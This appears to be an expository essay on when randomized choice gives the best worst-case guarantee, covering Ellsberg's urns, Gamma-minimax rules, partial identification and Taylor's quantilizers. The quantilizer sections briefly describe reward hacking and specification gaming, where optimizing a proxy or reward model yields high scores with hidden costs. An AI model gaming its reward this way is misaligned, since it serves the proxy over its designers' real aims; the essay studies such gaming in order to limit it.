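The Bayesian proof assumes that the state doesn't respond to the agent's choice. To see what happens when it does, suppose that one owner runs both the Anchor and the Bistro and employs one good chef. The restaurant with the chef serves food as good as its reviews, and the other serves food worth 0. The Canteen is closed. The owner wants the chef to cook for the regulars and not for the traveller.

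| Policy | Chef at the Anchor | Chef at the Bistro | Worst case if the owner places the chef before the draw | Worst case if the owner places the chef after the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book the Anchor | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book the Bistro | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw: Anchor 40%, Bistro 60% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

If the owner wrote the roster last week, without a thought for the traveller, the draw guarantees 3.6. It guarantees the same if the owner knows that the app uses a 40/60 draw but has to place the chef before seeing the result. If the owner can wait for the booking and then send the chef to the other restaurant, the traveller gets a 0 every time. The two worst-case values are

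before the draw: minⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ U(aᵢ, θⱼ)

after the draw: Σᵢ pᵢ minⱼ U(aᵢ, θⱼ).

The second formula is also a weighted average, but of each action's worst case instead of its expected value. The Bayesian proof therefore applies unchanged, and some single action is at least as good as any lottery.

The traveller gets the same guarantee whether the roster was written last week or the owner knows the odds, but the reasons to randomize differ. If the roster was written last week, the guarantee is useful only to a traveller without a trusted prior, because anyone who had one would book the restaurant with the higher average. If the owner learns the policy and responds to it, any predictable booking is worth 0, so even a Bayesian who expects this should randomize. Icard sets such cases aside as trivial exceptions because the state depends causally on the policy.

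What the designer wants is normally settled before an agent with a misspecified proxy randomly picks an option, so randomizing can hedge against the proxy's errors. The agent loses this hedge when someone can tamper with an option after the agent has picked it, like a seller who swaps in cheaper goods after receiving an order.

### Raiffa's coin and Ellsberg's urn

This question about timing is central to an old dispute over whether people should have a single prior. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices in which many reasonable people neither follow the standard axioms of probability-based choice nor wish to. Zappia (2015) recounts one of these choices in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*. There are two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most of the people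 Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on but preferred to bet on the urn with known proportions.

No single prior fits this pattern. Someone who prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think red has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. If they also prefer the known urn for a bet on black, they must think the same of black, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1. Economists call this preference *ambiguity aversion*. Ellsberg's evidence was informal and came mostly from university faculty, but it included decision theorists who kept to their choices after thinking them over.

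Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied in the same 1961 symposium that a player can bet on the unknown urn and toss a fair coin to choose the colour. As in the earlier urn game, the player then wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The known urn offers the same chance, so the player has no ambiguity left to avoid. In Zappia's account, Raiffa's main point was that people who violate the theory need to learn it.

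If Raiffa is right, people can protect themselves from being exploited by flipping a coin. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies an employer who deliberately leaves the terms of payment ambiguous and proves that the employer can profit from a worker's ambiguity aversion only if the worker can't randomize.

### Judging the bet before or after the toss

Raiffa's player tosses the coin and only then draws the ball. Once the coin has picked red, the player holds a bet on red from an urn of unknown composition, which is the bet that ambiguity-averse people dislike in the first place. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, points out that there are two ways to look at the toss. Colour by colour, it gives an even chance of winning. Coin result by coin result, it always leaves an ambiguous bet. Saito's model puts a weight δ on the first view and 1 − δ on the second.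 If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the urn could have any composition, the toss is worth

δ × ½ + (1 − δ) × 0 = δ/2.

Raiffa's argument corresponds to δ = 1, and at δ = 0 the toss is worthless.

The choice of view matters in practice because a player may want to reconsider after the toss. Suppose the Canteen is open again and the traveller's 40/60 draw selects the Bistro. The Bistro alone guarantees 0 and the Canteen guarantees 3, so a traveller who applies the worst-case test again will switch to the Canteen. If the traveller switches whichever restaurant comes up, the draw guarantees 3 instead of 3.6. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* that an ambiguity-averse person usually has to give up either dynamic consistency (carrying out the original plan) or consequentialism (judging options only by what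 can still happen).

For someone with a single prior, the order of the coin and the state makes no difference, but under ambiguity aversion it can, as Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, observe. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, tie the value of a coin to when the unknown probabilities are settled. In their model, nature moves twice. Before the agent acts, nature picks a *scenario*, which is a set of priors, and afterwards it picks one prior from that set. A lottery is worth

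min over M of Σᵢ pᵢ (min over μ in M of U(aᵢ, μ)),

where M is a scenario and U(aᵢ, μ) is the expected value of action aᵢ under the prior μ.

A bag of two chips, each red or blue, shows how this works. A player tosses a fair coin to choose a colour, then wins 1 if a chip drawn from the bag has that colour. If someone filled the bag before the toss, each scenario is a single composition, and the toss is worth ½. If someone fills the bag after the toss, there is one scenario containing every composition, and the toss is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0. Now suppose one chip goes in before the toss and one after. If the early chip is red, a bet on red wins at least half the time and a bet on blue may never win, so the toss is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. The value is the same if the early chip is blue.

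In other models, randomizing can make things worse. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, consider someone who could bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing and knows little about either. Tossing a coin to choose the city still leaves an ambiguous bet, and the person now has to think about two unfamiliar climates. In their model, the agent chooses which set of priors to use, which takes mental effort, and must use the same set for the whole lottery. In one example, each of two opposite bets is worth ½ when the agent considers it alone and can choose the priors that suit it. No set of priors suits both bets, so a coin toss between them is worth only ¼.

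The two models give different results because their formulas differ in curvature. Ke and Zhang's formula takes a minimum over weighted averages, which makes it concave in the probabilities, so mixing can help. Akita and Nakamura's takes a maximum over weighted averages, which makes it convex, so by Icard's condition no lottery can beat the best single action. An ambiguity-averse agent can therefore prefer to randomize, be indifferent, or prefer not to, depending on how the agent evaluates the lottery.

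### Do people use the hedge?

In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) gave 434 people a choice between two bags, each holding two poker chips. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the colours in the unknown bag were secret. A winning bet paid €10 on the known bag and €10.20 on the unknown one, so people who chose the known bag gave up a little money to avoid ambiguity.

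In the control group, each person picked a colour and then a bag, and 50% picked the known bag. In the other groups, people chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which choice counted. The die works like Raiffa's coin, because anyone who chooses the unknown bag both times has an even chance of €10.20 whatever chips it holds. Only 28.7% chose the known bag both times when the die was rolled before the choices and the result sealed in an envelope, and 25.3% did so when it was rolled after the chips had been drawn. Versions with six questions gave similar results.

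Random choices would also have produced 50% in the control group and 25% in the others, but all four combinations of bags would then have been equally common, and the combinations weren't. In the group with the late roll, 35 of 87 people chose the unknown bag twice, while only 6 chose it for red and the known bag for blue. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half the ambiguity-averse people acted as if they had noticed the hedge, and the other half treated each question separately. To their surprise, the timing of the die roll made no detectable difference.

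A follow-up with 215 people varied when the experimenters filled the unknown bag. If they fill it after the random selection, Ke and Zhang's model implies that the selection offers no hedge. Ambiguity aversion was still 11 percentage points lower with random selection than without it. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level and the pandemic had cut the sample well below its planned size.

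In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024) tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument once somebody explains it. Students could win $10 by betting on white from a box with 49 white and 51 red balls, or on green or yellow from a second box with green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Some could also choose a coin option, in which a toss after the draw set their bet to green or yellow. That option wins with probability 50% whatever the second box contains, so it is better than the 49% bet on white.

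Some students watched short videos before choosing. One video presented Raiffa's argument by showing that the chance of winning is even whichever ball is drawn. Another showed that neither coin result leads to a known chance of winning. Neither video recommended a choice. Students without the coin option first heard that they could imagine a toss.

| Videos shown | Bet on white, no coin option | Bet on white, coin option available | Chose the coin |
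|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| Raiffa's argument | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| Counterargument | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

After both videos, 58% of participants bet on white when they would have had to supply their own coin, and 23% did so when the experimenters offered to toss one and carry out the result. The difference is large, but Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that up to about a third of people want the hedge but can't randomize on their own and commit to the result. The 23% who turned down the coin are harder to explain, because they took a 49% chance over a 50% one. The toss came after the draw, so the models that depend on timing can't explain their choice either.

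The videos changed people's choices without changing any payoff, so a single choice in such an experiment is poor evidence of a settled preference. Among the students without a coin option, 17% said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3% of those who had the option.

Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice normatively appealing if the person still makes it after careful thought, and by that standard they find more support for ambiguity aversion than for a single prior. But people can think carefully and still be wrong, so the experiments can't show what is rational. Raiffa and Saito agree about every probability in the urn problem but disagree about whether to judge the bet before or after the coin lands, and counting people's choices can't resolve that disagreement.

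A designer who writes a draw into a program has good reason to judge the draw before it happens, because the program will carry out whatever the draw selects. Many of the students seemed to lack this commitment. The designer loses it too if someone who can overrule the program looks at each result and asks for another draw.

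## What if the agent has some idea which objectives are likely?

A booking app with thousands of past users has some evidence about what its next user wants, but not enough to give exact odds. *Robust Bayes analysis* uses a set of priors, because a single prior would overstate what the agent knows and the minimax rule would ignore it. The agent collects every prior it considers reasonable into a set called Γ (the Greek capital gamma) and judges each policy by how well it does under the prior in Γ that is worst for that policy.

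### From one prior to all of them

Let R(p, π) be the expected loss of policy p when the prior over states is π. The *Gamma-minimax rule* is the policy that achieves

min over p of max over π in Γ of R(p, π).

If Γ contains a single prior, the rule minimizes average loss under that prior, as a Bayesian would. If Γ contains every possible prior, it includes those that put probability 1 on one state. Average loss can't exceed the loss in the worst state, so one of these priors is always the worst, and the rule is Wald's minimax rule. *Γ-Minimax*, a tutorial by Vidakovic (2000), places the method between the Bayesian and minimax approaches.

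The choice between loss and regret can matter here too. Under one prior, expected regret equals expected loss plus a term for what the best action in each state would have achieved. The policy can't affect that term, so the same policy minimizes both. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that the term varies from prior to prior, so with several priors the two measures can lead to different policies.

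### A bar, a tea room and an interval

Suppose the app must book either a bar or a tea room. The loss is 1 if it books the wrong one for the user's mood and 0 otherwise. Let q be the probability that the user wants a quiet evening, which makes the tea room right, and let p be the probability that the app books the tea room. The expected loss is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + q(1 − 2p).

For a fixed p, the loss is a straight line in q, so the worst prior is at one end of the interval the app considers possible. At p = ½ the line is flat, and the loss is ½ for every q.

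| Policy | Worst expected loss if q is between 0.3 and 0.6 | Worst expected loss if q is between 0.2 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Tea room | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Even coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first interval, the even coin is the best policy. The worst expected loss is 0.6 − 0.2p for p below ½ and 0.3 + 0.4p for p above it, and both expressions reach their minimum of 0.5 at p = ½. With the second interval, the worst expected loss is 0.45 if the app always books the bar and rises with any chance of booking the tea room, so the app should book the bar every time.

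The first interval includes priors that favour the bar and priors that favour the tea room, while every prior in the second favours the bar. In any choice between two actions, including this one, randomizing helps only if the set includes priors favouring each action, because if every prior favours the bar, choosing the bar does at least as well as randomizing under each prior.

The condition isn't always sufficient. In the earlier choice between a familiar restaurant and a new one, the new one is the better choice under some priors, but no draw guarantees as much value as the familiar one does.

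The gain can also be tiny. If q lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the coin lowers the worst expected loss from 0.51 to 0.5.

### The least favourable prior

The minimax theorem has a counterpart for sets of priors. A *saddle point* is a policy p* and a prior π* in Γ such that

R(p*, π) ≤ R(p*, π*) ≤ R(p, π*)

for every prior π in Γ and every policy p. Neither the agent nor its imaginary opponent can then gain by changing its choice alone. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, show that p* is then a Gamma-minimax rule and that no policy does better than p* under π*. The prior π* is *least favourable*, meaning that even the best response to it has a higher expected loss than the best response to any other prior in Γ. With finitely many states and actions, a saddle point exists whenever Γ is convex, so that it contains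 every weighted average of its members, and also contains its boundary.

An app that knew q would book the more likely option and lose min(q, 1 − q) on average. If q lies between 0.2 and 0.45, this loss is highest at q = 0.45, where the bar is strictly better, so the app should book the bar. If q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the loss is highest at q = 0.5, the least favourable prior, where every policy loses ½. That prior alone doesn't identify the even coin as the best policy. As Grünwald and Dawid point out for this kind of loss, every lottery is a best response to even odds, but only the even coin protects against the other priors. In general, a lottery can beat every individual action only if at least two actions tie under the least favourable prior.

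The same method works for the traveller choosing between the Anchor, the Bistro and the Canteen. If the chance that the Anchor bought its reviews is between 30% and 50%, the least favourable prior is 50%, and booking the Anchor guarantees an expected 4.5. If the chance is between 40% and 70%, the range includes 60%, where the Anchor and the Bistro tie. The 40/60 draw is then best and guarantees 3.6, the same as for a traveller who knows nothing about the odds. Narrowing the range to between 59% and 61% leaves this guarantee at 3.6. The draw is then only 0.09 better than booking the Anchor, which guarantees 3.51.

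In the app's problem, the least favourable prior is the one that makes the choice hardest, which need not be a pessimistic one. Grünwald and Halpern (2014) respond similarly, in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, to the objection that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic. They note that the minimax choice often matches what a Bayesian would choose under a maximum-entropy prior, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow.

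### When more data can't settle the choice

Sets of priors are especially useful under partial identification, where even unlimited data leave several states possible. Suppose a ministry is considering a policy that had an effect of 1 in another country, and knows only that the effect at home is within 2 of that, so between −1 and 3. A larger trial abroad would not narrow this range. Rejecting the policy risks a regret of 3 and adopting it risks a regret of 1, so the two-action regret formula gives a 75% probability of adopting.

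In practice the ministry has only an estimate of μ, with normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) derives an exact minimax-regret rule for a broad class of such problems. The rule randomizes unless the range of effects that the data leave open is small relative to the sampling error.

We can see why in the ministry's problem. Let g(μ) be the overall probability of adopting when the effect abroad is μ, averaged over the errors in the estimate. The largest expected regret at that μ, for μ between −k and k, is

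max{(k + μ)(1 − g(μ)), (k − μ)g(μ)}.

At μ = 0 this is at least k/2 for any rule. To keep it from exceeding k/2 at nearby values, g must equal ½ at zero and have a slope of 1/(2k) there. The rule "adopt if the estimate is positive" has a slope of 1/(σ√(2π)), which is too steep once k exceeds about 1.25σ. Randomizing makes g less steep. With σ = 1, it lowers the largest expected regret only from 1.05 to 1 when k = 2, but from 7.94 to 5 when k = 10.

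Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that when the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules are minimax-regret optimal, and all of them randomize for some data. These rules can give different adoption probabilities for the same estimate. With σ = 1 and k = 2, one optimal rule compares the estimate with a randomly drawn threshold, and it adopts the policy with a probability of about 95% when the estimate is 2. Another randomizes less often than any other optimal rule. It adopts the policy with certainty when the estimate is above about 1.88, rejects it below about −1.88, and raises the probability of adoption linearly in between. Officials who find lotteries hard to defend would presumably prefer this rule.

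Two other common criteria help little. The first rejects a rule only if some other rule is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that every rule in their setting passes this test, including one that adopts the policy only when the estimate is negative. The second selects the rule with the highest worst-case welfare, which is to keep the old policy regardless of the data, because a harmful effect is always possible.

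### Rules fixed before the data and rules chosen after

An agent with a set of priors, Γ, can apply the worst-case test at two different times. It can choose a complete decision rule before seeing the data (the *ex ante* version), or it can wait for the data, update every prior in Γ, and then choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss (the *conditional* version). The two versions give the same decisions when there is only one prior. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that this doesn't generally hold for sets of priors.

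Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, work out the difference for problems like the ministry's, using regret. Their Γ has a single, simple prior for the effect abroad, which here is +1 or −1 with even odds. It puts no restriction on the effect at home except that it lies within k of the effect abroad. For k = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of adopting the policy:

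| Standard deviation of the estimate | Rule fixed before the data | Rule chosen after the data |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 87% if the estimate is positive, 13% if negative | 75% if positive, 25% if negative |
| σ = 2 | 100% if positive, 0% if negative | 75% if positive, 25% if negative |

(For σ = 1, the rule fixed before the data is one of infinitely many that are equally good.)

The conditional rule randomizes in both rows, even though a Bayesian who has seen the data has no reason to. It does so because the data don't show how the effect at home differs from the effect abroad, and the ministry still has to hedge against that difference. With less accurate data, the rule fixed in advance doesn't need to randomize, because errors in the estimate already make the decision unpredictable enough.

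Waiting does worse by the ex ante standard. With σ = 1, the conditional rule has a worst-case expected regret of 0.99 before the data arrive, compared with 0.75 for the rule fixed in advance. But once an estimate of 1 arrives, adopting with probability 75% has a worst-case expected regret of 0.93, compared with 1.07 for adopting with probability 87%. A ministry that applies the test again at this point will want to abandon its plan. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues prove that, if randomizing is allowed, the two approaches agree only when the sign of the effect abroad determines the sign of the effect at home.

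### Changing the plan after seeing the data

Critics of Gamma-minimax object to this *time inconsistency*. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which the agent knows in advance that it will change its mind. Suppose two thirds of the app's users want a quiet evening. Before booking, the app learns whether the user is on a phone or a laptop, but it doesn't know how the device relates to the user's mood. If it chooses a rule beforehand, it should always book the tea room, for an expected loss of ⅓. Once it sees either device, however, the share of that device's users who want quiet could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best worst-case choice is to flip a fair coin, with an expected loss of ½.

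Grünwald and Halpern reply that the two answers come from different games against an imaginary bookmaker. If the bookmaker must fix the link between device and mood before anyone sees the device, always booking the tea room is right both before and after the observation. If the bookmaker can choose the link afterwards, tossing the coin is right at both times. The agent has to decide which bookmaker it is guarding against. This is a good answer for a designer who can fix the app's rule in advance, but it doesn't stop an agent that can reconsider from switching games halfway through.

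Another solution is to require Γ to be *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if combining the observation probabilities from any member with the state probabilities given each observation from any members always produces a distribution in the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if Γ is rectangular, any rule that is minimax after every observation is also minimax beforehand. In the example, though, the smallest rectangular set that contains Γ is the set of all distributions. Using that set would make the app consistent, but the app would lose its only useful fact, that two thirds of users want quiet, and would toss a coin from the start.

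### Choices that no prior supports

A Gamma-minimax agent can also choose something that isn't best under any prior it considers reasonable. The Canteen, for example, has the best guarantee of the three single bookings, but under every prior either the Anchor or the Bistro is worth more on average.

Grünwald and Dawid's existence result answers this objection if the agent may randomize and Γ, the set of priors it considers plausible, is convex. The Gamma-minimax rule is then a best response to some prior in Γ or on its boundary. For example, the 40/60 draw is a best response to a 60% chance that the Anchor is the fraud.

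The answer is weaker if Γ isn't convex. Suppose the app is sure that q is either 0.3 or 0.6. The even coin still has the lowest worst-case loss, but the bar is better at 0.3 and the tea room is better at 0.6. Including the values in between adds 0.5, the prior that supports the coin, and doesn't change the worst case because expected loss is linear in q. But 0.5 is the right prior only for an app that considers 0.6 twice as likely as 0.3. An app that considers them equally likely should use their average, 0.45, and book the bar.

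### Drawing the boundaries of the set

The recommendation can depend heavily on where Γ ends. If the app's records show that q is between 0.3 and 0.49, the app should always book the bar. If they show that q is between 0.3 and 0.51, it should toss a coin. The worst expected loss rises only from 0.49 to 0.5, but if q is really 0.3, the coin has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the bar.

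One suggestion is to soften the boundary by weighting each prior, but the weighted priors average into a single prior, which makes the agent an ordinary Bayesian again. Grünwald and Halpern reply that hard boundaries are sometimes natural. In the Monty Hall problem, for instance, the host never opens the door that hides the prize, so some probabilities are exactly zero.

Another reply is to base the set on what the data can inform. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) keeps one prior for what the data can inform and allows every possible prior for the rest. The decision then doesn't depend on a guess that no evidence could correct, but it can still depend on the remaining prior. If the ministry's prior for the effect abroad were ±0.5 instead of ±1, then under the conditional rule it would adopt after a positive estimate with probability 62.5% instead of 75%.

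*Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019) also uses data to limit which possibilities the decision-maker guards against. The data come from experiments that send fictitious job applications to employers to detect racial discrimination. The results reveal only some features of how discrimination varies between employers, so a minimax auditor guards against every distribution that fits those features. This auditor investigates more employers than one who trusts a single fitted model, because the worst case is missing a vast number of employers who each discriminate modestly. Investigating more employers also leads to a higher error rate.

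### When data improve a robust decision

An agent with a set of priors might expect data to help by shrinking the set. In *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, Cheng (2026) asks when a robust decision based on data is at least as good, under the true probabilities, as the robust decision made without the data.

In Cheng's main example, Netflix can promote a film aggressively or mildly. Aggressive promotion yields 2 if a user likes the film and −1 otherwise, while mild promotion yields ½ if the user likes it and 0 otherwise. Either every user likes the film with probability ⅓, or each user likes it with probability 3/5 or 1, and this probability may differ between users. The worst case is ⅓, where aggressive promotion yields 0 on average and mild promotion yields 1/6, so without data Netflix should promote the film mildly.

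Suppose each user's true probability of liking the film is ⅓, and a third of a large sample like it. A common method, *maximum likelihood* updating, keeps only the explanations that make the data most probable. For every user who likes the film and two who don't, the true explanation gives those responses a probability of ⅓ × (⅔)² ≈ 0.148. An explanation that assigns probability 1 of liking the film to the user who liked it and 3/5 to the other two gives 1 × (2/5)² = 0.16. The method therefore discards the true explanation. Netflix then promotes the film aggressively, and Netflix's expected payoff falls from 1/6 to 0. Cheng instead keeps every explanation whose average probability is close to the observed frequency, which retains the true one once the sample is large enough.

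Cheng proves that an improvement is guaranteed only if the set still contains the truth. When the set shrinks, this condition is also sufficient in *monotone* problems, where every option's payoff is a constant plus a nonnegative multiple of the same quantity. The film problem is monotone because both kinds of promotion have higher payoffs when users like the film.

The guarantee fails if Netflix is deciding whether to include the film at all. Including it pays 1 if a user likes it and −1 otherwise, while removing it pays 0 if the user likes it and 1 otherwise. Without data, the robust choice is to remove it. If the true probability that each user likes the film is 3/5, the data rule out a probability of ⅓, and the robust choice becomes to include it. This lowers the expected payoff from 2/5 to 1/5, even though Netflix has ruled out a false explanation. Cheng proves that no set of explanations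 can guarantee an improvement in every decision problem unless the data effectively identify the truth. A set that contains the truth still provides a weaker guarantee, that the new decision's expected payoff is at least the old decision's worst-case payoff, which here is 0.

In a monotone problem, all the options have the same worst case, so randomizing between them can't raise the guaranteed value. Randomizing can help only in problems that aren't monotone, where data may also do harm. If Netflix could include the film with probability ⅓ and remove it otherwise, its expected value would be ⅓ whether or not a user likes the film. This policy has the best guaranteed value both before and after the data arrive, so Netflix would have no reason to change its decision.

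## Why can sampling from the top fraction give the best guarantee?

The worst-case methods so far need a list of possible true objectives or of priors over them, and a booking app can't list every objective its users might have. But the app may have good reason to think that its review scores are about right for the places where people usually eat. A *quantilizer* uses this knowledge by drawing an action at random from the best-scoring part of ordinary behaviour.

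Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, *New paper: “Quantilizers”*, gives the example of a program that maximizes its winnings on the stock market, regardless of whether this crashes the market. Human traders seldom cause crashes, so a program that picks from the trades they might plausibly make probably won't cause one either.

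### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, written γ, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions. It might reflect how often people take each action. It also needs a number q between 0 and 1. A *q-quantilizer* then works as follows:

1. Rank the actions by proxy score, from highest to lowest.
2. Go down the ranking and add up the base probabilities until the total reaches q.
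3. Draw one of the actions passed on the way, using the base probabilities divided by q so that they add up to 1.

If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. Suppose an app uses q = 0.4 in a town with four restaurants:

| Review score | Share of local people's dinners | Probability under the 0.4-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
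| 9 | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 15% | 37.5% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The top two restaurants account for 20% of dinners, so the third contributes 20 of its 30 percentage points to make up the top 40%. The "top fraction" is measured by base probability, not by the number of restaurants. The average score is 7.1, compared with 4.95 for an app that copies local people.

The last column shows the *density ratio*, the probability that a policy gives an action divided by the probability that the base distribution gives it. For a q-quantilizer, this ratio never exceeds 1/q, which is 2.5 here. With q = 1, the quantilizer copies the base distribution, and with a small enough q, it always takes the best-scoring action that the base distribution includes.

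An agent can sample from the top fraction without listing every action. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests training a model to imitate people whose behaviour seems safe, scoring a sample of its outputs to find the cutoff for the top fraction, and then drawing new outputs until one meets the cutoff. For a top fraction q, the last step takes 1/q draws on average, or 100 for q = 0.01. A simpler approximation, *best-of-N*, is to draw N outputs and keep the highest-scoring one.

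### The assumption about hidden cost

Let U(a) be the proxy score of action a and V(a) its true value. The *hidden cost* c(a) = U(a) − V(a) is the amount by which the proxy overstates the action's true value. Taylor's guarantee rests on two conditions:

- c(a) ≥ 0 for every action, so the proxy never understates an action's value.
- Σₐ γ(a) c(a) ≤ k, so the average hidden cost under the base distribution is at most k.

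The second condition limits only the average hidden cost, so a rare action can still be terrible. With k = 0.005, an action that people take once in a thousand times could have a hidden cost of 5, and one they take once in a million times could have a hidden cost of 5,000. The condition sets no limit for an action that people never take.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls behaviour that meets the second condition a *k-adequate* demonstration. The idea is that good teachers may leave some requirements out of their instructions only if their own behaviour shows them. Similarly, *When to use quantilization* says that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook the ones they often commit themselves.

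Developers of language models face a similar situation when they use a reward model, a program trained to predict which outputs people will prefer, as the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a reward model can predict well on the kind of outputs it was trained on but poorly once optimization has changed the language model's outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that best-of-N is vulnerable to reward hacking if the reward model is accurate only on typical outputs. That condition is close to Taylor's assumption, with the original language model as the base distribution.

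### The proof

The proof has four steps. It starts with the most that hidden cost can do to an arbitrary policy p. Let R be the policy's largest density ratio. Then

Σₐ p(a) c(a) = Σₐ [p(a)/γ(a)] γ(a) c(a) ≤ R Σₐ γ(a) c(a) ≤ Rk.

The worst case reaches this limit. Suppose all the hidden cost is on the action a\* with the largest density ratio, with c(a\*) = k/γ(a\*). The average under the base distribution is then exactly k, and the policy's average is p(a\*) × k/γ(a\*) = Rk. A policy that gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution has no guarantee, because that action's hidden cost could be arbitrarily large.

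A q-quantilizer has a density ratio of at most 1/q, so its average hidden cost is at most k/q. In MIRI's summary, a 0.1-quantilizer has an average cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This bound holds however the proxy ranks the actions.

The third step shows that, among all policies whose density ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest average proxy score. The limit on the ratio means that the probability of each action a is at most γ(a)/q. If a policy gives some probability to a low-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, moving probability from the first to the second raises the average. Once the best-scoring actions are all at their limits, no such move remains, and the resulting policy is the q-quantilizer.

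The same fact appears in finance and statistics with losses in place of scores. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) considers the highest average loss that reweighting a population can produce when no weight may exceed 1/α. This maximum is the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in the worst fraction α. *On the Neyman-Pearson problem for law-invariant risk measures and robust utility functionals* likewise describes a risk measure that is defined by a limit on the density ratio and equals an average over the upper quantiles.

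Finally, let M(q) be the average proxy score of the q-quantilizer. Take any policy whose largest density ratio is R, and set q = 1/R. Its average score is at most M(q), by the third step, and its worst average hidden cost is k/q, by the first. Its guarantee is therefore at most M(q) − k/q, and the q-quantilizer guarantees at least that much. So the best guarantee that any policy can have is

max over q of [M(q) − k/q],

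and some quantilizer achieves it.

### A thousand restaurants

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and locals eat at each equally often, so every base probability is 1/1000. The scores run from 0.001 for the lowest-ranked restaurant to 1 for the highest, in steps of 0.001. The average hidden cost is at most k = 0.005. Every restaurant could be overrated by 0.005, or 999 scores could be correct and one restaurant could have a hidden cost of 5 because it gives people food poisoning.

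The average score of the top fraction q is 1.0005 − q/2, so the guarantee is

1.0005 − q/2 − 0.005/q.

Its derivative is −1/2 + 0.005/q², which is zero at q = 0.1.

| Policy | Average score | Worst average hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the top restaurant | 1.000 | 5.000 | −4.000 |
| Draw from the top 10 (q = 0.01) | 0.996 | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| Draw from the top 50 (q = 0.05) | 0.976 | 0.100 | 0.876 |
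| Draw from the top 100 (q = 0.1) | 0.951 | 0.050 | 0.901 |
| Draw from the top 200 (q = 0.2) | 0.901 | 0.025 | 0.876 |
| Copy local people (q = 1) | 0.501 | 0.005 | 0.496 |

The best quantilizer guarantees about 0.90, copying local people guarantees about 0.50, and the maximizer guarantees −4. Drawing from only the top 10 restaurants guarantees no more than copying local people does.

No other single booking has a better guarantee than the maximizer's. Any fixed choice has a density ratio of 1,000, so its hidden harm could be 5, and the top restaurant has the highest score to offset it. In the earlier example with the Anchor, the Bistro and the Canteen, most of the gain over the maximizer came from caution, because the Canteen was a safe booking. In this city, any restaurant could be the one that poisons its guests, so the app can limit the danger only by giving each one a small chance of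 being booked.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. The apple we pick is very likely to be fine, even if we can't be sure about any particular one.

The guarantee still covers only the average outcome. If the top restaurant is the bad one, a traveller who uses the 0.1-quantilizer has a 1% chance of an evening there worth −4. As in the example with the chef, the random draw helps only if the hidden losses are set before the draw. If all the scores are correct, the maximizer gets 1 while the quantilizer averages 0.95.

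The simpler best-of-N method does fairly well here. Picking the best of ten random restaurants gives an average score of 0.91. It selects the top restaurant with almost ten times its base probability, so the worst average hidden cost is about 0.05 and the guarantee is 0.86. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 0.90 because it has a higher average score and nearly the same limit on hidden cost.

### Why not pick one good action?

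Readers of Taylor's idea often wonder why the agent should choose its action at random. In the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, the opening post suggests sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always taking the action at the 99th percentile.

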